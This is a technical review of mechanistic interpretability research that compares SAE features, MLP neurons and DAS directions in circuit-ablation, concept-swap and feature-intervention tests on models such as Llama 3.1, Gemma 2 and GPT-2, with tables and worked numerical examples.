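Suppose one neuron inside an MLP block detects plural nouns, and the down-projection adds its value times (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to an output with four coordinates. Keeping this signal takes one unit if we count MLP activations and four if we count MLP outputs. In Llama 3.1 8B the output has 4,096 coordinates, so the signal from a single neuron can be spread over thousands. An SAE trained on MLP outputs can learn this direction as one feature. It then needs fewer units than the output coordinates do, but it has only recovered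 a unit that the model already had.

Arora and colleagues ran the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 prompt pairs to find each circuit and 40 to test it. With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs at similar scores, but circuits of SAE features were still somewhat smaller. When they replaced integrated gradients with RelP, about 200 MLP neurons reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which closed the remaining gap with SAEs trained on MLP outputs. The model has roughly 459,000 MLP neurons at every token position.

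The two studies used different units and different scores, but other experiments help to separate the effects of these changes. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated the test on Pythia-70M with RelP, keeping the original SAEs and kind of neuron. RelP found better neuron circuits than integrated gradients did, but about 100 features still explained most of the behaviour, while explaining half of it took roughly 1,500 neurons. A better score therefore did not remove the SAE's advantage on that model. In Llama, changing the kind of neuron removed most of the advantage before RelP was applied. The original result is therefore stronger evidence about the axes of the MLP output than about neurons in general.

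The models also differ, which leaves some doubt. Arora and colleagues suggest that the gated MLP blocks in newer models may let them store more features while keeping the activations sparse. Pythia's MLP blocks have no gates, and neither study of Pythia-70M tested its MLP activations. The finding seems robust in the newer models. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, MLP activations again gave far smaller circuits than MLP outputs and came close to SAE features, whether the SAEs for the 2B model had about 16,000 or 65,000 features. MLP activations also did best when the researchers scored units from single prompts instead of pairs, and when they set ablated units to zero instead of the average.

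The distribution of attribution scores helps explain the result. Among MLP activations, a few neurons have very high scores, so a short list captures most of the total effect. These neurons are spread through the model's layers, whereas the highest-scoring MLP output coordinates are concentrated in the last two layers.

### What still favours SAE features

Arora and colleagues test each kind of unit separately. When they ablate MLP activations, the attention heads keep running, and the formula counts only what the MLP activations add. A faithfulness near 1 therefore means that 200 neurons reproduce the MLP activations' contribution. It doesn't show which heads carry the grammatical number from "secretaries" to the end of "The secretaries near the cars". A circuit of SAE features can include features of the attention outputs and the residual stream, so it can also describe that step.

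Features may also be easier to interpret. Crowdworkers surveyed by Marks and colleagues rated features as significantly more interpretable than neurons, especially the features in the circuits. But the neurons in that survey were again coordinates with arbitrary axes, so the ratings don't show how MLP activations would compare.

Arora and colleagues looked at the labels in a 500-node circuit for "The secretaries near the cars". They found middle-layer neurons at the subject and the word after it that track whether a noun is singular or plural, including one that responds to plural nouns in several languages. At the last word, they found late-layer neurons that track the form of the verb, including one that is active before forms of "be" in English, Italian and Dutch.

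The automatic labels were less clear. The plural-noun neuron's label for positive values was about "words indicating qualities or categories", and the researchers recognised its role only by reading the passages that activated it most. MLP neurons in this model can take large negative values, so each neuron needs a label for each sign. For example, another neuron in the circuit takes negative values on plural subjects in English and positive values on what seem to be plural verbs in Spanish and Portuguese.

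Size is a problem for both kinds of circuit. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is too large for a person to interpret easily, and including the connections between neurons makes it larger still. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80 per cent. But using neurons leaves no reconstruction error and doesn't require training a dictionary, so a researcher can study any model, or any stage of a model's training, without that extra step.

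### Do the same units recur?

A circuit's average faithfulness doesn't show whether the model uses the same units on every prompt. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this on six tasks, including addition, the John-and-Mary sentences and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the top 10 per cent of units by attribution score. The task's circuit consisted of the units in that top 10 per cent on at least half the prompts.

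They then ablated the circuit and compared the damage with that from ablating a random set of the same size:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the full model}}$$

If a model normally answers 90 per cent of questions correctly, 80 per cent without the random set and 35 per cent without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is (80 − 35) / 90 = 0.5. The researchers also measured a specificity gap, which is the accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit minus the average loss when they ablate the circuits of the other five tasks.

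They compared three kinds of unit in Gemma 2 2B, using published residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000 features per layer and scoring all the units with EAP-IG:

| | Attention heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the model | 234 | 239,616 | 425,984 |
| Average size of a task's circuit | about 23 | 2,242 | 226 |
| Share of one prompt's units that belong to the task's circuit | 91–100% | 9.4% | 17.3% |
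| Specificity gap, as a share of normal accuracy | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |

When circuits are made of whole heads and MLP blocks, the same ones appear on almost every prompt, but they also appear on every task. Ablating the addition circuit harms performance on science questions about as much as ablating the science circuit does. Neurons and features are much more specific to a task, but most of those that matter on one prompt don't matter on most other prompts.

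The feature circuits are about ten times smaller than the neuron circuits, with similar necessity and specificity. On the four tasks where ablating the circuits made a clear difference, necessity was 0.57 to 0.75 for features and 0.61 to 1.03 for neurons. (It can exceed 1 if ablating the random set improves accuracy.) Much of the difference in size comes from how the units were selected. Most SAE features are off on any given prompt and get a score of zero, so Li and Subramani took the top 10 per cent of only the 10,700 to 31,100 features with nonzero scores, or about 1,100 to 3,100 features per prompt. For neurons they took 10 per cent of all 239,616, or about 24,000. The neuron lists were therefore 8 to 22 times longer before any ablation. The result shows that ablating a few hundred features can do as much damage as ablating a few thousand neurons, but not that the neuron circuits had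 to be so large. A direct test would compare circuits with equal numbers of units.

The set-up may also understate the features' importance, because the researchers held the reconstruction error at its normal value while they ablated features. The share of variance that the SAEs left unexplained ranged from 6 per cent at the first layer to 53 per cent at layer 22, so some of the relevant information may have survived in the error.

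The advantage in consistency is smaller than the averages suggest. Features recurred more than neurons on five of the six tasks, but most of the difference came from addition, where the share was 41 per cent for features and 4 per cent for neurons. On the two sets of science questions, features recurred only 2 to 5 per cent of the time. SAEs with about 65,000 features gave similar results on the three tasks that Li and Subramani checked, although a larger dictionary might be expected to lower the figures by splitting features.

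A circuit shared across a task's prompts can miss the features that explain a particular output, as the John-and-Mary task shows. Ablating the 256 features in the task's circuit left the model's accuracy at 100 per cent. But when the researchers ablated each prompt's own top 10 per cent of features, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20, which makes the name at least 160,000 times less probable. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt.

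### Two scores can give two circuits

Li and Subramani also compared scoring methods across five models with up to 4 billion parameters. EAP-IG and RelP often selected different units for the same task. The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of units in both by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.16 for neuron circuits, so two circuits of 1,000 neurons each would have about 276 in common. It was 0.23 for heads and MLP blocks, less than the overlap of 0.56 between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks.

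Some of this disagreement may come from how the researchers ran the methods. They computed RelP's gradient only on the altered prompt, while EAP-IG averages gradients along the path from the altered prompt to the original. As with the AND and OR gates, the starting point can affect which units seem to matter.

The neuron circuits from the two methods nevertheless did almost equal damage when the researchers ablated them, with an average necessity of 0.49 for EAP-IG and 0.50 for RelP. So two mostly different circuits can pass this test equally well. A high score is evidence that the chosen units matter, but not that they are the only ones that do or that they make up *the* mechanism. Researchers who compare SAE features with neurons should use more than one scoring method, as Arora and colleagues did, because the result might otherwise depend on which method suits which units.

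### MIB's test of scoring methods

Mueller and colleagues built the circuit track of *MIB* to compare scoring methods on fixed tasks and models. Its circuits consist of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks. Its main results include no SAE features, though a separate track on concepts does include them. The circuit track can therefore show which scoring methods are more reliable, but not whether SAE features are better units for circuits than heads and MLP blocks.

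A comparison at one circuit size could favour one method by chance, so the researchers measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections to all of them. They summarise the results with two numbers. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share $k$ of the connections, then

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right|dk$$

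The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task better, and the circuit-model distance (CMD) is closer to 0 for circuits that behave more like the full model. If faithfulness is 0.5 for the smaller half of the circuit sizes and 1.5 for the larger half, CPR is 1, the same as for a method that matches the full model at every size, but CMD is 0.5. A method that selects only units with a positive effect can score well on CPR, but a low CMD also requires including the units that work against the right answer.

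Both numbers give little weight to small circuits, because sizes up to 1 per cent of the connections make up only 1 per cent of the range of sizes, while sizes above half make up 50 per cent. A method could find excellent small circuits, the kind a person might be able to read, and hardly improve its score.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to perform the John-and-Mary task with a circuit they had specified, so they could check the methods against a known answer. They call this test InterpBench, after an earlier project. Its score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection in the true circuit above one outside it, so 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5.

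These are some of the main results. All columns except the first give CMD:

| Method | InterpBench (higher is better) | John and Mary, GPT-2 | John and Mary, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Easy science, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
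| EAP-IG on inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Learned masks | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – |

The random circuits score close to 0.75 because their faithfulness stays near 0 until they include most of the model. If faithfulness is 0 until a circuit includes half the connections and then rises in a straight line to 1, CMD is exactly 0.75.

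EAP-IG on inputs did best on average, but EAP, EAP-IG on activations and learned masks were competitive. Methods that select whole nodes did badly, partly because *MIB* counts all of a node's outgoing connections towards the circuit's size, even if the task uses only a few of them.

Exact edge patching measures the true effect of every connection. It had the best score on GPT-2, but on Qwen-2.5 it was far behind methods that only approximate it, and on InterpBench it did worse than random. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. Exact patching is so slow that they had to run it on fewer examples, and it measures the effect of removing one connection at a time, whereas the test removes many together. Two connections that back each other up, like A and B in the OR gate, both score zero, but a circuit that leaves out both loses the behaviour. Learned masks consider many connections at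 once, but they were not the best method overall either.

Arora and colleagues later ran RelP on the five Llama 3.1 tasks in *MIB*. RelP and plain EAP both had an average CMD of 0.08, while EAP-IG on inputs had 0.10. RelP therefore has a clear advantage on individual neurons but only ties with plain EAP when the units are whole heads and MLP blocks.

### How the choice of ablation changes the score

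"Removing" a unit can mean setting it to zero, to its average value, or to its value on a second prompt. The choice can change which circuit looks best, even in a model that only adds numbers together. Suppose the logit difference is $P + Q - 4$, with these values:

| | $P$ | $Q$ | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The parents" | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| "The parent" | 3 | −2 | −3 |
| Average | 4 | 0 | 0 |

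We can test the circuits {P} and {Q} on "The parents" by ablating the other unit:

| Ablated unit takes | Faithfulness of {P} | Faithfulness of {Q} |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5/7 = 0.71 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| Its average | 1/3 = 0.33 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Its value on "The parent" | 2/6 = 0.33 | 4/6 = 0.67 |

Zero ablation makes P look more important because its value is large, although most of that value is the same for both prompts. The other ablations make Q look more important because it changes more between singular and plural. The last two rows agree exactly because this model is additive. In a real model they can differ, since later layers may respond unexpectedly to a combination of average values that no actual text produces.

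Zero is a more common value for SAE features than for neurons, so setting both to zero could disturb the model more when neurons are ablated. This has not changed the main conclusions in studies of features and neurons so far. Arora and colleagues found that MLP activations were the best basis under both zero and mean ablation. Li and Subramani repeated their tests of neurons, heads and MLP blocks with mean ablation, and the losses in accuracy correlated at 0.80 or higher with those from zero ablation. Switching to mean ablation raised the specificity gap for neurons with EAP-IG from 29 to 36 percentage points.

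In *MIB*, the choice of ablation had a larger effect. For the John-and-Mary task on GPT-2, EAP had a better CMD when it used values from a second prompt to find the circuit (0.03) than when it used averages (0.29). But the benchmark tests every circuit with values from a second prompt, which gives an advantage to methods that search the same way. On InterpBench, where the correct circuit doesn't depend on the choice of ablation, EAP did slightly better with averages, at 0.78 against 0.73. The better CMD scores may therefore be partly due to using the same ablation in the search and the test.

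The size of a faithful circuit also depends on which outputs it must reproduce. All the results above measure a contrast between answers or accuracy on a narrow task. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) instead tried to reproduce the probabilities of all possible next tokens on ordinary Wikipedia text. In ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, about 0.1 per cent of the connections was enough to recover the most likely token, but 1 per cent recovered only 40 to 60 per cent of the total probability. For a text of 100 tokens in a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, 1 per cent is about 50,000 connections. They ranked connections by the size of the vector each one carries, without measuring its effect on the output, so a better score might find smaller circuits. Even so, 200 neurons that reproduce the choice between "are" and "is" fall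 far short of explaining everything the model predicts after "The parents".

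## Tests that swap one concept between inputs

Ablating a circuit can show that its units matter, but not what information they carry. A concept swap tests a more specific claim, for instance that certain units carry the information the model uses to identify a city's continent.

### Moving Paris to Asia

Suppose a model is completing "Paris is on the continent of", and we set the units thought to hold the continent to their values for Tokyo. If those units hold the continent and nothing else about the city, the model should answer "Asia", but under the same swap it should still say that people in Paris speak French. We need the language question because copying Tokyo's entire activation would also produce "Asia", but it would change the model's other answers about Paris to match Tokyo.

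Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(b,c)} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}(b, c) = y^*(b, c)\right]$$

Here $b$ is the prompt the model is running on, $c$ is the prompt that supplies the new values, and $N$ is the number of such pairs. The model's answer after the swap is $\hat{y}$, and the answer that the hypothesis predicts is $y^*$. Each match counts as 1 and each mismatch as 0. If half the prompts ask about the continent and half about the language, three kinds of swap would score as follows:

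| What the swap changes | Continent of Paris | Language of Paris | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the continent | Asia | French | 100% |
| Nothing | Europe | French | 50% |
| Everything | Asia | Japanese | 50% |

A useless swap scores about 50 per cent, so a score of 64 could mean that the language always stays the same but the continent changes only 28 per cent of the time. Swapping everything can also score above 50, because some pairs of cities share a language or a continent.

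Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced the benchmark that contains the city prompts in *RAVEL*. They compared five families of methods on Llama 2 7B, and a version of distributed alignment search (DAS) with several training objectives did best.

### The concept track of MIB

Mueller and colleagues included RAVEL in the second track of *MIB*, which tests how well different units isolate a concept. The track covers:

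- the continent, country and language of a city
- the position of the right answer to a multiple-choice question and the letter that labels it, both for simple questions about the colour of an object and for school science questions
- whether to carry a one in two-digit addition
- the position and identity of the repeated name in the John-and-Mary sentences

For most of these concepts, the researchers tried several token positions at each layer of the residual stream and kept the best one. They left out prompts that the model answered wrongly without a swap. They used SAEs from the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope suites.

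For neurons, principal components and SAE features, a trained mask chooses which units to swap. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, write the new value of a unit as

$$f = \left(1 - \sigma(m/T)\right) f_b + \sigma(m/T)\, f_c$$

Here $f_b$ and $f_c$ are the unit's values on the two prompts, $m$ is a number that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training gradually lowers the temperature $T$, which pushes the unit towards using only one of the two values. If $m = 1$, the unit takes 73 per cent of its new value from the second prompt when $T = 1$, and practically all of it when $T = 0.01$. If $m$ is negative, the unit ends up keeping its original value.

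These are the results for Gemma 2 2B, as average IIA over all layers with the best layer in brackets:

| Concept | DAS | Masked neurons | Masked principal components | Masked SAE features | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City: continent | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| City: country | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| City: language | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 50 (56) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |
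| Colour question: position | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Colour question: letter | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| Science question: position | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| Science question: letter | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 78 (98) | 70 (89) | 63 (100) |
| Addition: carry | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |

The full-vector method swaps the whole activation. Its perfect scores for the answer letter are expected, because swapping everything at the last token of the last layer replaces one answer with the other. For this concept, the average scores across layers are more informative than the scores at the best layers.

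Masked neurons had a higher average than masked SAE features for all eight concepts in the table, and for the same eight in Llama 3.1 8B. The gap ranged from 1 to 14 points and averaged about 7. It was at most 4 points for facts about cities and reached 14 for answer positions.

SAE features scored one point higher than neurons at the best layer for three concepts, all in Gemma: continent (72 against 71), language (59 against 58) and carrying (44 against 43). Such a small lead is weak evidence, especially for carrying, where Mueller and colleagues consider all of Gemma's results to be at chance.

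SAE features did better against principal components, with the higher average in 10 of the 16 comparisons and a tie in one. They led by 1 to 3 points on every fact about cities in both models. They also led by about 15 points on the letter in colour questions, but Mueller and colleagues suspect that about 100 examples were too few to find good principal components. Principal components led by 8 to 17 points on the science questions.

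The track also includes the John-and-Mary sentences, but has no SAE results for them. The researchers swapped parts of attention-head outputs in GPT-2 and measured the squared error in the predicted logit difference. DAS had the lowest error for both concepts, at 2.20 for the name's position and 2.08 for its identity, while masked neurons had errors of 2.22 and 2.35.

### When two concepts predict the same answer

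The addition results show how the choice of prompt pairs can make a test appear to succeed. Suppose a model is adding 17 + 75 = 92, and we replace its "carry" value with the one from 11 + 71 = 82. The second sum has no carry, so the hypothesis predicts that the answer will change from 92 to 82. But the answer would also change to 82 if the swap simply copied the tens digit of the second answer.

In Llama, DAS appeared to find the carry when the researchers used pairs like this one, but it failed completely on random pairs. Mueller and colleagues conclude that DAS had probably found the tens digit instead. With the earlier pair of 17 + 25 and 30 + 47, copying the tens digit would give 72 rather than the predicted 32. The researchers suggest that these models may have no separate "carry" variable, or may represent it in a way that no linear method can isolate.

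### Does DAS have an unfair advantage?

DAS learns its directions from examples of the answers it should produce, while the SAEs were trained without information about which concepts the test would use. DAS's lead over SAE features therefore comes partly from supervision. Mueller and colleagues accept this and treat DAS as an estimate of what is achievable rather than as a fair competitor to unsupervised methods.

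This objection doesn't explain why neurons did better than SAE features. *MIB* trained a mask over each with the same pairs of prompts and the same goal, and the directions of both stayed fixed during training. Residual-stream neurons also have arbitrary axes, like the neurons in Marks and colleagues' tests, which needed much larger circuits than SAE features did. If SAE features were closer than these neurons to the concepts in *MIB*, a mask over the features should have done better.

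SAE features do have one handicap. *MIB* keeps the reconstruction error from the original prompt when it swaps features. If we swap every feature, the new activation is

$$b + Dz_c + e_b = h_c + (e_b - e_c)$$

where $h_c$ is the activation on the second prompt, and $e_b$ and $e_c$ are the errors on the two prompts. Swapping every neuron gives exactly $h_c$. If part of the information about the continent is in the error, no choice of SAE features can move it. A low score could therefore mean that the features mix concepts together, or that the SAE failed to capture the concept at all.

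IIA also doesn't depend on how many units the mask selects. Swapping a concept through five SAE features scores the same as swapping it through 500 neurons if both swaps work equally well. An SAE's main advantage in circuit tests, that it needs fewer units, therefore doesn't raise its IIA.

Gemma Scope and Llama Scope date from 2024, so newer SAEs might do better. Korznikov and colleagues' RAVEL results give no sign of this, though their set-up was different. A BatchTopK SAE did no better than one of their partly random controls at a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

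### Earlier swaps in GPT-2

Chaudhary and Geiger had already found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small. They used 40 cities whose country and continent the model knew, and tried to move one fact without the other. They compared neurons, DAS and four public SAEs, two of which Apollo Research had trained to preserve the model's output as well as its activations. When the researchers moved the country at layer 1, the results were:

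| Units | Country moved | Continent preserved | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94% | 93% | 94% |
| OpenAI's TopK SAE | 95% | 51% | 73% |
| Neurons | 96% | 46% | 71% |
| Apollo SAE, output and later layers | 86% | 33% | 59% |
| Apollo SAE, output only | 84% | 24% | 54% |
| Bloom's standard SAE | 49% | 36% | 43% |

OpenAI's SAE was slightly ahead of neurons at layer 1 but slightly behind at layer 5. There were only 320 test swaps for each concept, so neither difference is reliable.

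The neurons were not a strong baseline, though, because neither mask separated the country from the continent well. The mask for moving the country swapped 89 per cent of the neurons, which nearly always worked but also changed the continent in more than half of the tests. The mask for moving the continent swapped 12 per cent, which preserved the country in 97 per cent of tests but moved the continent in only 48 per cent.

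Chaudhary and Geiger also ran the model on each SAE's reconstruction without swapping anything. At layer 1, OpenAI's SAE preserved 95 per cent of the model's knowledge of countries, but one of the Apollo SAEs preserved only 1 per cent. Swaps with that Apollo SAE still produced the right country 86 per cent of the time, which is hard to explain unless the two tests treated the reconstruction error differently. This discrepancy makes it unclear how much of the SAEs' poor performance came from bad reconstruction.

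DAS's average of 94 per cent shows that the two facts can in principle be separated. The test pairs were new but used the same 40 cities as the training pairs, so the result doesn't show that the directions would work for other cities.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tried to avoid assuming that an SAE has a fixed set of features for each human concept. They studied the John-and-Mary sentences and first built a supervised dictionary for comparison. The feature for a value $v$, such as the name "Mary", is the average activation on prompts with that value minus the average on all prompts:

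$$u_v = \overline{h}_{v} - \overline{h}$$

Each edit changed "Mary" to another name $w$ by subtracting $u_v$ from the activation and adding $u_w$. More than 80 per cent of the time, the model gave the same answer after this edit as it did with an activation copied from a matching prompt.

For the SAEs, the researchers allowed a different choice of features on every prompt. An algorithm removed active features one at a time, or added features from the second prompt, to bring the activation as close as possible to the target. They then checked whether the model's answer changed as it should. This procedure doesn't require labelled features and doesn't penalise an SAE for using different features for the same concept on different prompts.

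Editing a few features in SAEs trained on John-and-Mary sentences could change the position of the names and, to a small extent, the correct name. With SAEs trained on general web text, it often took 32 or more edits to have a clear effect. These general SAEs did about as well as SAEs with random, fixed directions trained on John-and-Mary sentences. The two kinds of SAE differ in both their directions and their training data, so the comparison doesn't show that the general SAEs' features were no better than random. Makelov and colleagues also did not tune their SAEs thoroughly.

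The researchers did find one reason an SAE might miss a cause. In one attention head's queries, both the correct name and the repeated name affected the output, and removing either changed the logit difference by about 0.5. The SAEs trained on these sentences found features for many of the correct names but few of the repeated ones. The correct names had slightly larger directions in the activation, and when the researchers shrank these directions, the SAEs found more features for the repeated names. An SAE's training can therefore favour a concept that takes up more of the activation over one that affects the output just as much.

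### Concepts that nobody has named

All these tests start with a concept the researcher has already chosen, whereas exploratory work tries to find one. Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that SAEs are poorly suited to working with chosen concepts. They suggest using SAEs to look for unexpected concepts that bias a model's output or predict health outcomes. On this view, poor results on known concepts are no reason to stop using SAEs for discovery.

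In the addition test, the researchers hypothesised that the model carries a one, but no method found good evidence of it. Researchers can use DAS to reject a hypothesis, but not to find out what the model does instead. An SAE might help in such cases because it provides a list of candidate features before anyone has a hypothesis. Lamsiyah and colleagues agree that a reusable set of features can help with exploration, even if a supervised method does better on a chosen target.

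Someone who finds a new concept with an SAE can name it, write pairs of prompts that differ in it, and run a swap test. If the features that suggested the concept do worse on that test than a mask over neurons, the SAE still helped to form the hypothesis, but its features are not the best account of how the model represents the concept. Peng and colleagues' argument supports using SAEs as a source of hypotheses, but it is not evidence that a feature found this way caused the output.

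### Changing the output by an unused route

DAS may find a direction that the model doesn't normally use to produce its answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that swapping the value along such a direction can still change the answer as predicted.

Suppose, for example, that an MLP block has two neurons. The first has the value 3 on "The parents" and −3 on "The parent", but it has no effect on later layers. The second is 0 on both prompts, but later layers add twice its value to the logit difference. A separate route through the model determines the verb and gives the usual logit difference of +3 or −3.

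Now suppose DAS picks the direction halfway between the two neurons, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Swapping the value along this direction from "The parent" into "The parents" gives

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + vv^\top(h' - h) = \begin{pmatrix}3\\0\end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-6\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\-3\end{pmatrix}$$

The second neuron now has the value −3, which it has on neither prompt. The logit difference becomes 3 + 2 × (−3) = −3, so the model answers "is", as it would if $v$ represented the number of the subject. The opposite swap also works, so IIA is 100 per cent.

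| What we swap | New activation | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | (−3, 0) | +3 |
| Second neuron | (3, 0) | +3 |
| Both neurons | (−3, 0) | +3 |
| The direction between them | (0, −3) | −3 |

The same happens whenever a direction combines two perpendicular parts of equal size: a disconnected part $d$, which differs between the prompts but has no effect on later layers, and a dormant part $s$, which could affect later layers but doesn't differ between the prompts. If $v = (d + s)/\sqrt{2}$, then

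$$vv^\top(h' - h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d^\top(h' - h)\right)(d + s)$$

The difference along $d$ determines how far the activation moves, and half of that difference lies along $s$, where it can change the output.

MLP activations have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each MLP block projects 3,072 activations down to 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the activation dimensions have no effect on later layers. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names in John-and-Mary sentences, once in an MLP block and once in the residual stream. They measured how much the swap reduced the logit difference between the correct and the repeated name. A reduction of 100 per cent makes the two names equally likely.

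| What the researchers swapped | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

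As in the small example, swapping the entire MLP activation didn't move the model towards the other name, but swapping one direction within it did. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect without the disconnected part, which suggests that the model uses that direction.

### The dispute over what counts as an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. One of their objections is that a direction that changes only 4.2 per cent of answers has failed the IIA test, so nobody should have mistaken it for a good explanation. They also warn that the reduction in logit difference can be misleading. If a swap lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by half although the model's behaviour barely changes.

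That warning doesn't fit the MLP result very well. The logit difference averaged about 3.5 before the swap, and reducing it by 46.7 per cent lowers the odds in favour of the correct name from about 33:1 to about 6.5:1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a substantial effect for one direction, since several parts of the model usually contribute to the same answer. A researcher who relied on IIA would still have rejected the direction.

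Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because it can reject directions that the model uses. Their example, a tiny network from Makelov and colleagues' paper, turns an input $x$ into the hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second value plus the third, so its output is $x$. Both sides accept that the third value carries the signal. With an input of 1, swapping in the third value from an input of 5 changes the output to 5. But Wu and colleagues calculate that the output is only 1.8 if the disconnected part is removed from the swap.

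This figure depends on whether we rescale the direction to a length of 1 after removing the disconnected part. Wu and colleagues don't rescale it, so they use the shorter direction (0, 0.4, 0.2). Makelov and colleagues' definition of a swap requires rescaling, which makes the output 5, and the third value passes the test. But the misleading direction in this network, halfway between the first two values, then passes too. With or without rescaling, the test can't tell good directions from bad ones here.

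The deeper disagreement is about whether there is any illusion. Wu and colleagues see these directions as facts about how the network represents information, since no set of axes is privileged in linear algebra. Makelov and colleagues concede this for the tiny network, where rotating the hidden values can make the misleading direction look like the real one. They reply that in GPT-2 a similar rotation would have to mix activations from an MLP block and the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model. Their objection is therefore strongest when independent evidence shows which parts carry the signal, as Wang and colleagues' circuit did here.

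Makelov and colleagues also reported the effect in a test of factual recall, but they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that this training may only produce a direction that makes the model return the second prompt's answer. They recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists the absence of dormant routes among the assumptions that activation patching studies usually leave unstated. The assumption also matters for SAE features, because a feature's direction can combine a disconnected part with a dormant one. DAS is more exposed to this problem because it searches every possible direction for one that changes the answer, while a mask can only choose from a fixed list. Most of the DAS results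 in *MIB* come from the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the problem less likely. A misleading direction there could still raise DAS's score, but it couldn't explain why masked neurons did better than masked SAE features.

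## Tests that change single features and measure the effect

A concept swap can exchange hundreds of features at once. To show that one SAE feature contributed to an output, a researcher has to change only that feature and measure the effect. Repeating this for many features also tests the method used to select them, since features it scores highly should have large effects.

### Scores from a probe, effects in the model

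Xie and Al-Moubayed ran such a test on sentences from film reviews. They used an SAE to encode GPT-2's layer-7 activation at the last token of each sentence, then trained two probes (separate classifiers) to predict from the SAE features whether the sentence was positive. One probe was linear, meaning it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. The other was a small neural network. Each was right about three-quarters of the time.

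In one study, researchers scored each feature's contribution to a linear probe's output separately with SHAP (which uses Shapley values), integrated gradients, and gradient times input. To measure effects, they raised one feature's coefficient at a time, in proportion to that feature's usual strength, and recorded the change in GPT-2's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful". They did this for 116 features that had a nonzero weight in the probe and were active on at least 5 per cent of sentences.

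A rank correlation is 1 if two lists put the features in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. These are the results for the small network, ignoring the signs of scores and effects:

| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and gradient times input | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients and SHAP | 0.62 |
| SHAP and gradient times input | 0.42 |
| SHAP and measured effects | 0.28 |
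| Integrated gradients and measured effects | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input and measured effects | 0.20 |

The methods agree with one another better than they agree with the intervention results, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they have found the features that matter. With 116 features, though, the true value behind a correlation of 0.28 could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.44. For the linear probe, the three methods are mathematically identical, so they would agree perfectly whether or not they had found the right features.

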